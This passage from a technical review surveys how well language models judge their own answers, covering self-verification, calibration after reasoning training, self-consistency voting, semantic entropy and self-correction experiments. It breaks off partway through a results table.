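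Self-verification has a smaller advantage over LL-SUM than over LL-AVG, which is a weak baseline because averaging brings the options' scores closer together. Suppose two options have five tokens each, with total log-probabilities of −5 and −10. The first option gets a probability of 99% from the totals but only 73% from the averages, −1 and −2. The effect is stronger for longer options, so LL-AVG partly measures answer length. Qwen-7B's gain on ARC is 0.33 over LL-AVG but 0.13 over LL-SUM. On TruthfulQA, self-verification does worse than LL-SUM for all three models that had done well on ARC.

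When a model may decline to answer, the choice of confidence measure affects how many questions it can answer reliably. If at most 10% of the answers it gives may be wrong, Qwen-7B can answer under 1% of the questions on ARC using LL-AVG, 33% using LL-SUM and 46% using self-verification, so the extra pass for self-verification is useful there. On TruthfulQA the figures are 0.4%, 11.8% and 0.3%, so the extra pass brings no benefit.

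The comparison with LL-SUM isn't quite fair, however. Phalod scored LL-SUM on its own picks but had self-verification judge LL-AVG's picks, which are sometimes different. A method can therefore have a higher AUROC and still leave more wrong answers. For Phi-2 on TruthfulQA, LL-SUM has the higher AUROC, but after each method drops its least confident fifth of answers, 52% of those LL-SUM keeps are wrong, against 49% for self-verification. A cleaner test would have the model verify LL-SUM's picks, or would combine the two signals.

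Prompt wording mattered in some cases. A second version of the verification prompt changed only the opening sentence, to present the task as an audit. On ARC, this changed AUROC by at most 0.026. On TruthfulQA, it raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, which turned a clear loss against LL-AVG into a tie. Qwen-7B's score barely changed on either set. Better ranking did not bring better calibration. On ARC, where Qwen-7B's verdicts ranked answers best, their calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.166 for LL-AVG.

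### Does longer reasoning help?

Phalod's models gave their verdicts without writing out any reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Every model answered each question, reasoned about how sure it was, and chose one of ten confidence levels. Across six question sets, the reasoning model did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons.

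On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of 0.129. A reasoning version of it, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had an ECE of 0.042. Better answers don't explain the improvement, because the two models were right about equally often, 71.8% of the time for the chat model and 72.7% for the reasoning version.

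The researchers then looked for the part of the chain that did the work. They cut chains off at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level at each cut. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along the chain. The chat models' did not. Next they had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill's chains and gave the edited versions back to the model:

| Chain the model reads (TriviaQA) | ECE | AUROC |
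|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from trying out alternatives and going back on earlier steps, while explicit thinking about confidence contributed little. Oddly, removing hedges made the model overconfident but better at ranking its answers. It had started to use almost only two confidence levels, 95% and 65%, and its answers at 95% were mostly right. Chat models also improved when Yoon and colleagues put three examples of exploratory reasoning in the prompt.

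Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, also found that reasoning models were better calibrated on maths and science, but they were often worse calibrated on factual questions. Both teams compared Qwen2.5-32B with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. On SimpleQA, which consists of obscure factual questions, ECE was 0.623 for the chat model and rose to 0.702 for the reasoning model.

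Differences in the questions and the scoring probably account for most of this. The models usually got the trivia questions right, but they were right only 5 to 7% of the time on SimpleQA, and reasoning can't recover a fact that a model never learned in training. Zeng and colleagues also let models decline to answer and left those cases out of the calibration figures. Across SimpleQA and a second factual set, the 32-billion-parameter chat model declined 2,492 times and its reasoning version 76 times. The chat model's ECE therefore excluded many of its likely errors. Declining is itself a form of self-assessment, and the reasoning models had largely stopped doing it. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company, but its calibration was still poor, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515.

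The maths results are also hard to interpret because accuracy changed so much. On AIME problems, reasoning training cut the ECE of the 32-billion-parameter model from 0.752 to 0.240, while accuracy rose from 10% to 66%. If the models were overconfident at every level, average confidence rose only from about 85% to about 90%, and ECE fell because accuracy rose. AUROC is better evidence that confidence also became more useful for identifying errors. It rose from 0.695 to 0.813, and a model with further reinforcement learning reached 0.928.

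There is little evidence that reasoning for longer further improves a reasoning model's stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues forced models to think more by adding "Wait" to the end of a chain of thought, and found no dependable improvement. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at three effort settings on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, but was 0.121 at high. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for numerical estimates with ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Effort had no consistent effect, and no combination of model and effort gave ranges that contained the true value more than 44% of the time.

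Two papers argue that long reasoning is harmful, but neither establishes this. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash larger thinking budgets and found that its confidence ratings became too high. But the model was guessing how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in the UN climate panel's reports, rather than rating its own answers.

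Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions. They report that expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015 as the reasoning budget grew, which would mean calibration improved, contrary to the paper's title. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. ECE can't be smaller than that gap, so the two results can't both be right for the same answers.

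### Recent models on hard questions

Test-makers now write questions hard enough that frontier models often fail them, but the models' stated confidence tends to stay high. Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, include calibration error as well as accuracy. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for the exam, calculates this error as the root-mean-square gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, which gives large mismatches extra weight. *HLE-Verified* (February 2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in the exam and scored models on both the original and corrected versions.

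| | Accuracy, original | Calibration error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 | 43.3% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55 | 38.8% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 46.8% | 32 |

Mistakes in the exam caused part of the apparent overconfidence. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points on the questions that the checkers revised, because some of its confident "errors" had been correct answers or answers to flawed questions. Even so, a calibration error of 32 to 46 points on the corrected exam is large.

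*MSQA* (July 2026) found similar results on factual questions from many languages and cultures. Most models were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE) was 34 points for GPT-5.2, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68 for Qwen3-Next. The paper calls GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, but that is a generous description of a gap covering a third of the scale.

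Newer models differ in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. It gave almost every answer a confidence between 90 and 100%, which leaves little room to rank them by confidence. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more widely. It was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

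The hardest questions are in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026). On 12 August, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, with a probability for each. There was no answer key for the model to have memorised. The model then worked on the problems until 1 September. The researchers excluded problems that already had a solution or were stated unclearly, which left 87.

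The model resolved nine, with computer-checked proofs. This is an impressive mathematical result, but the model's forecasts were very inaccurate, since its probabilities implied that it would resolve about 54. Its average forecast was 61.7%, and its success rate was 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better). Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

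The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70, so someone with limited computing time could reasonably start with the problems it rated highest. The AUROC is uncertain, though, because there were only nine successes and some of them shared an argument. Khaitan and colleagues say the model typically erred by mistaking a plausible reduction for a full proof. It reduced the one problem it had rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it never proved.

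### A person takes the same test

*ConfidenceBench* allows a small comparison between models' confidence estimates and a human's. Its questions cover spatial puzzles, precise calculation, word lookup in well-known books (such as the fifth word of a given chapter), and facts that nobody could know without having been there. A volunteer with internet access answered all 200 questions, at one minute each, and gave a confidence figure for each answer. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did marginally better at 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small recent model, scored 0.367.

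The near-tie in Brier scores makes the models look better at judging their own answers than they were, because the score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% confidence on every question would have given it a score of 0.143. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time overall (the figures by category average 66%), and stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208. Compared with these flat figures, the volunteer's stated confidence halved the score, and Gemini's reduced it by a little over a quarter. On this test, the volunteer separated right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini, the most accurate model, did.

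That is weak evidence about human introspection, because people with a search engine and a minute per question know whether they found the passage, and because one volunteer can't represent people in general. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did find that the volunteer and the best models shared one kind of underconfidence. On the unknowable questions, many models stated 25% confidence, as if guessing blindly, but were right considerably more often than that.

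### Hard questions or bad answers

A model can score well on any of these tests by judging how hard the question is, without checking its answer. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 95% of the easy ones right and 35% of the hard ones. A rater that sees only the questions, and gives 95% confidence for easy ones and 35% for hard ones, is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.83, higher than most of the figures in Phalod's table. Such a rater can recognize that a three-step sum is riskier than a one-step sum, but it can't detect an error in a particular solution, such as 17 × 24 = 398.

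Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model's forecasts draw on knowledge specific to that model by comparing two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was better at forecasting its own results than the other's, which suggests some model-specific knowledge, but the effect was small.

Models don't seem to draw on a record of their past performance either. In a quick experiment for *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own scores on a general capability index. They guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 put itself at about the same level as the smaller Haiku 5.5. Variengien suspects that such estimates come from descriptions of older models in the training text. Training a model on its own results can make its confidence more accurate, but Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*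 that on unfamiliar subjects the trained confidence followed how consistently the model answered rather than how often it was right.

There is better evidence that confidence responds to the reasoning as well as to the question. In one of the chains that Yoon and colleagues cut into pieces, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the correct answer, "Cleisthenes", at every cut, but its confidence changed. It rose after the model recalled a supporting fact, fell when the model considered Pericles, and rose again when the model ruled him out. The question stayed the same, so its difficulty can't explain these changes.

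The model may still pick up only shallow cues from the text. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that suppressing certain stock phrases in the reasoning changed the confidence estimates, and that phrases about rechecking tended to go with lower confidence. Zeng and colleagues found higher confidence after shorter reasoning. A reader could notice both cues by skimming the reasoning, without checking any of the arithmetic.

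Separating the two explanations requires holding the question fixed. One can run the pencil problem many times, collect a confidence figure for each run, and check whether runs ending in 340 get lower figures than runs ending in 350. A rater that responds only to difficulty will score 0.5 on that comparison, even if it does well on a mixed set of questions.

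## Agreement between repeated answers

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, a vote among repeated answers, as a way to get better answers. The model reads a few worked examples and a question, and the software samples several chains of thought at a temperature above zero. A parser extracts the final answer from each chain, for instance the first number after "The answer is". The most frequent answer is selected, and its share of the samples serves as its confidence.

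Wang and colleagues reasoned that many lines of reasoning can lead to the same right answer, whereas mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. On grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single chain of reasoning built from the most likely token at each step, and 74.4% with a vote among 40 sampled answers per question. But voting can only select an answer that the model produces. When a smaller model, UL2-20B, had to join the last letters of four words, it scored 0% with and without voting.

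Counting votes is easy when answers are numbers. If they are sentences, "Paris" and "It's Paris" look like a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group sampled answers by meaning before they measure the spread. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. In its simplest version, semantic entropy is

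SE = −sum over groups of p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of samples in group c. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0. In the pencil problem, a split of six, three and one gives 0.90. If the four dissenting samples all gave different answers, the entropy would be 1.23, although the winner's share would still be 60%.

Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, semantic entropy from ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for P(True). Semantic entropy therefore worked better than asking the model to judge its own answer, but it took much more computation. P(True) improved with model size, so the gap may be smaller today. Semantic entropy can also group answers wrongly, as when it counted launch dates of "1998" and "1 October 1998" as disagreeing.

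Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that may well change when the model is asked again. They say it doesn't help with a misconception that the model learned in training and repeats every time.

### When the favourite answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 30% of samples, the same wrong answer in 55%, and various other answers in the remaining 15%. Voting lowers accuracy from 30% with one sample to about 19% with ten, 4% with 40, and less than 1% with 100. As the number of samples grows, the wrong answer's share settles at 55%, nearly twice the right answer's share, so the result looks fairly confident. More samples only make it more certain which answer the model gives most often.

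The same arithmetic explains why voting often works well. If 55% of samples give the right answer and 30% give the wrong one, a vote among 40 samples raises accuracy from 55% to about 96%. Voting removes random slips but not systematic errors. The winner's share is 55% and the semantic entropy is the same whether the winning answer is right or wrong, so an observer can't use either measure to distinguish the two cases.

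*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. With 64 samples per question, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Most of the losses were limited because the model's accuracy on those questions was already low, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

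Voting therefore didn't hurt the total score here, but it worked less well as a measure of confidence. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Both are small models without reasoning training, and the test was very hard for them, so these rates won't carry over to stronger models.

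### How often models repeat a mistake

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent only if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. As models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Voting across repeated answers therefore fails to reveal a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes.

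On these errors, semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors. That collapse follows almost directly from the definition. If every wrong answer in the test has perfect agreement, right answers can at best tie with them. The result for P(True) is more informative. It also did worse on self-consistent errors, but it stayed above 0.5 for all four models on both question sets, ranging from 0.53 to 0.75. A model's verdict can thus contain some information about exactly those errors on which agreement has none. (Probes did better still, and a second model helped because it often didn't share the error.)

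*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, the mathematics competition. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. A correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1 even when the ranking is perfect. Ding calls the correlations weak, but converted to AUROC, ignoring ties, they range from roughly 0.6 to 0.87, so agreement was close to useless as a predictor of correctness in the worst case and quite good in the best.

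The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the worst case. It had at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record model versions, so the exact figures are uncertain. Ding repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and found the same pattern. GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more often than GPT-4.1-mini's did, but each model was right 48% of the time.

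Newer models make fewer errors, but many of the remaining errors are consistent. Bahuguna cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions, 60% of all errors, or about 6% of all answers, had a consistency of at least 0.8. Answers that agree can still be highly accurate on such questions, mostly because the models are usually right, but checking for agreement would miss most of the mistakes.

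Training a model to reason at length might be expected to reduce this problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect by running Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. The study measures how likely it is that two wrong answers to one problem, drawn at random, are the same:

C = sum over wrong answers a of nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

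Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ the number that give answer a. If six samples are wrong, and four give 340 and two give 360, C is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. With reasoning on, C rose in all ten comparisons, typically by 0.13. The rise was nearly as large on problems that both modes often got wrong, so it isn't explained only by the fact that the problems a reasoning model still fails are harder.

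Reasoning also made errors less frequent. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting helped about as much with reasoning on as with it off. Agreement remained a strong signal on MATH-500, the set of competition problems, with an AUROC above 0.9 in both modes. On the other four benchmarks together, its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.83 with reasoning on and 0.87 to 0.89 with it off.

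Guessing also lowers some scores on multiple-choice tests, because no signal can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. On GPQA, agreement between Gemma-3-12B's answers had an AUROC of only 0.605, but Althoubi calculated that about half of the model's right answers were guesses and that the highest possible AUROC was 0.735.

The choice of tasks can also make consistent answers look less reliable than they are. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), 52 of the 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard task ended in a wrong answer. But tasks were classed as hard because four models had mostly failed them, so a high error rate was to be expected. When answers were scored more loosely, consistent behaviour was again associated with better results, even on the hard tasks.

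### Weighting the votes

If some samples deserve more trust than others, a weighted vote could pick a correct answer that only a minority of samples reached. Suppose three samples end in 340 with a P(True) of 0.3 each, and two end in 350 with 0.8 each. A plain vote picks 340, but a vote weighted by P(True) picks 350, by 1.6 to 0.9.

This can only work if confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues tested this in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) by sampling 30 answers per question and comparing every right answer with every wrong one. P(True) was higher for the right answer in 62.3% of pairs. The figure was 56.1% for a stated rating from 0 to 100 and 52.2% for a yes-or-no rating, even though the yes-or-no rating was the best calibrated of the three. Self-assessment therefore depends on the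 particular solution, but only modestly.

Tested on nine models and about 17,000 questions, their weighted vote needed ten samples to match the accuracy of a plain vote with 18.6. That is 46% fewer samples, not counting the small amount of extra computation for the verdicts. With equal numbers of samples, accuracy improved by only 1.1% in relative terms. Plain voting improves slowly after the first few samples, so it needs many more to make up even this small difference.

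Other studies found less benefit from weighting votes. Wang and colleagues had already tried weighting them by the probability of each reasoning chain, adjusted for length, and scored 74.1% on grade-school maths, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting. The weighted and plain votes matched 98.5% of the time. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, for a net gain of about 0.2 percentage points. With 1,171 problems and a correction for 280 tests, the study could easily have missed a gain of one percentage point. The two results are compatible if the true benefit is between zero and one percentage point.

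Weighting each answer's vote by the model's confidence improves accuracy only slightly over a plain vote, even when the confidence scores have been trained for accuracy. On trivia questions with 16 samples each, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports 78.59% for the plain vote and 79.05% for the weighted one. Picking the single most confident answer scored only 77.75%. Choosing a correct answer whenever the samples contained one would have scored 87.19%, so both ways of using confidence missed some correct answers that were among the samples.

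Bahuguna's measurements suggest why token probabilities are such poor weights. By the time a model writes its answer letter, its reasoning has usually determined which letter it will write. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more likely than the next option. This ratio was somewhat higher for right answers across questions, but there was no detectable difference between right and wrong answers to the same question.

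A signal based on the chain itself may work better. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes cutting a chain short, letting the model complete it again and checking whether it reaches the same answer. Bahuguna reports that the model repeated its answer more often when the original chain was right than when it was wrong, in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The AUROCs for distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same problem were 0.54 to 0.80.

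### Dropping weak chains

Discarding samples is more drastic than weighting them. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how sharply peaked the model's token probabilities are along a chain and average this over stretches of about 2,000 tokens. They rank the chains by the result and take a vote among only the top 10%. The accuracy figures below are for 512 samples per problem, and the last column shows accuracy when chains are ranked by their final stretch.

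| | One sample | Plain vote | Weighted by average confidence | Top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting alone again changed almost nothing. Filtering helped DeepSeek-8B a great deal and hurt GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, another mathematics competition. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to high confidence in wrong chains. Each of these tests has only 30 problems, so the jump from 69.6% to 83.9% amounts to about four problems. The researchers averaged over 64 runs, which makes the figures for these problems more stable but gives little evidence of how the method would do on others.

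The reduction in computation is more dependable. A version that works during generation first produces 16 full chains to set a confidence threshold. It then stops any new chain whose confidence drops below the threshold, and stops sampling once one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote. On four mathematics competitions, the strict setting cut the number of generated tokens by 44 to 85% and changed accuracy by −0.9 to +7.8 points. A lenient setting cut tokens by 19 to 59%, with accuracy within two points of the plain vote. The reduction isn't all due to confidence, because a plain vote could also stop early once its samples agree. *CGES* (2025) uses confidence-weighted probabilities both to choose an answer and to decide when to stop, and also reports less computation at similar or better accuracy.

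As a measure of whether to trust the final answer, agreement is hard to improve by adding other signals from the same model. Althoubi combined it with five of them, including self-verification and chain length, and the average change in AUROC was −0.0003 on benchmarks that the combination had not been fitted to. Chain length is a serious alternative when compute is limited, because it needs one sample instead of eight. It scored 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500, where longer chains tend to mean harder problems, but it lost more accuracy than agreement did on unfamiliar benchmarks.

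### Answers that change between days

Current models still make random mistakes, even on simple questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. The best score is 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). This standard is demanding because a model that is right 99.9% of the time on a question has only a 90% chance of answering it correctly 100 times in a row.

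In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test closer to everyday use. The charity's staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked repeated answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. One of the five criteria was consistency, meaning materially the same answer over time and across different wordings. The charity found clear failures in "a handful of cases", including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

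These answers did change, but random sampling may not be the only cause. Over ten weeks, a company may update its chatbot, a web search may return different pages, and the correct answer may change. A set of 22 chosen questions also can't establish a general rate of inconsistency. Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, and describing rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Repeating a question may reveal an inconsistent answer, but it won't reveal errors like these if the chatbot makes them every time.

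## Experiments that ask a model to correct itself

Unlike repeated sampling, self-correction experiments prompt a model to doubt its answer. In the standard protocol, the model answers a question, critiques its answer in response to an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then answers the question again with the critique in view. Each round takes two extra calls, one for the critique and one for the new answer. Self-correction counts as intrinsic only if the model works without an answer key, a search engine, a program that tests the result, or help from a second model.

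### Accuracy after each round

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of review on three question sets where earlier papers had reported gains: GSM8K (grade-school maths), CommonSenseQA (everyday reasoning with five options per question) and HotpotQA (factual questions that require combining several facts, here without access to documents). GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 questions from GSM8K, 1,221 from CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA. The other models answered random samples of 200 questions from each of the first two sets, and GPT-4 also answered the 100 HotpotQA questions. The last column shows accuracy when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right.

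| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | Answer key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
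| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Without the answer key, every model ended below its starting accuracy on every set. Some drops were small, such as GPT-4-Turbo's final loss of three questions out of 200 on GSM8K. But GPT-3.5 lost 37.7 points on CommonSenseQA in the first round, so at least half of its right answers must have become wrong. The wrong options in that set often sound relevant, and asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them.

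On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its initial answer 74.7% of the time over two rounds. When it did change its answer, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to repair a wrong one. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo changed their answers less often. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. (GPT-4's first-round drop on GSM8K is the one that Reitich analysed.)

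### Where the earlier gains came from

The use of an answer key explains much of the earlier optimism. If the process stops whenever an answer is right, revision can't make a right answer wrong, so accuracy can't fall. On CommonSenseQA, a model could get most of the reported gain by guessing. If it learned only that its answer was wrong and picked at random among the options it hadn't tried, it would fix half of its errors in two attempts, on average. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the reported 89.7%.

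Other gains came from weak first prompts. In one earlier experiment, the model had to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that all of them had to appear. The review prompt then instructed the model to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5, coverage of the concepts rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after review. When they put the full requirement into the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before review and fell to 75.1% after it.

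A fair test must also account for the extra computation that self-correction uses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was correct 76.7% of the time. Debate among three copies, which used nine responses in all, raised accuracy to 83.0%, but a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### Finding the error and fixing it

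Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought from Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, including arithmetic, sorting words and tracking objects that people swap, and labelled the first mistake in each chain. In one chain, the model is sorting four words alphabetically and leaves out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were.

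The models often failed to locate mistakes. GPT-4 had the best overall score, finding the exact location (or correctly reporting no mistake) in 52.9% of chains when it judged each step separately. PaLM 2 scored at most 24.7% on the chains it had written itself. More elaborate checking didn't reliably help. When GPT-4 reasoned about every step before judging it, its score on tracking objects rose from 65% to 91%, but its score on logical deduction fell from 68% to 10%. Tyen and colleagues suspect that extra calls give a model more chances to mark a correct step as a mistake.

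They then gave PaLM 2 the true locations of the mistakes. The software deleted the mistaken step and everything after it, sampled a different step in its place, and let the model finish. Depending on the task, this turned 18 to 44% of wrong answers into right ones, and 0 to 11% of right answers into wrong ones. Right answers could become wrong because some chains of reasoning contain a mistake but still end correctly.

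The title's "can correct them" overstates the result, since most wrong answers stayed wrong. The model also didn't reason about its error, because it never saw the deleted step. Restarting from a random step fixed 5 to 22% of wrong answers, so part of the gain came from trying again. But knowing the mistake's location roughly doubled the repairs on most tasks, which supports the claim that finding mistakes was the bottleneck. The overall benefit depends on the starting accuracy. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on tracking objects, the same rates of fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones would raise a solver's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

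Newer models are much better at finding these mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave the same chains to reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 located 64% of the mistakes in word sorting and 83 to 92% in the other four tasks. The paper compares this with 17 to 62% for GPT-4, but those scores come from the simplest prompt, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the progress.

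The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 51% on word sorting, while the ordinary version scored 3%. The reasoning version also led by about 20 points on both logical deduction and bracket matching, but the two scored about the same on arithmetic and object tracking. Reasoning training therefore seems to help a model find mistakes on some tasks but not others. PaLM 2 made the mistakes in these tests, and a model that finds them may still overlook its own.

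### An outside checker gets the credit

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses problems where a short program can check any proposed solution. The Game of 24 involves combining four numbers to make 24. Graph colouring involves colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its terms disguised.

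GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the solution, it tried again, given the earlier attempts and criticism, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a program judged the solutions instead and reported either only that the answer was wrong or what the first error was. In another variant, GPT-4 answered the original question up to 15 times without feedback, and the program picked out a correct answer if there was one.

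| Problems solved out of 100 | One answer | GPT-4 judges itself | Program says "wrong" | Program names first error | 15 fresh attempts, program picks | Vote among 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
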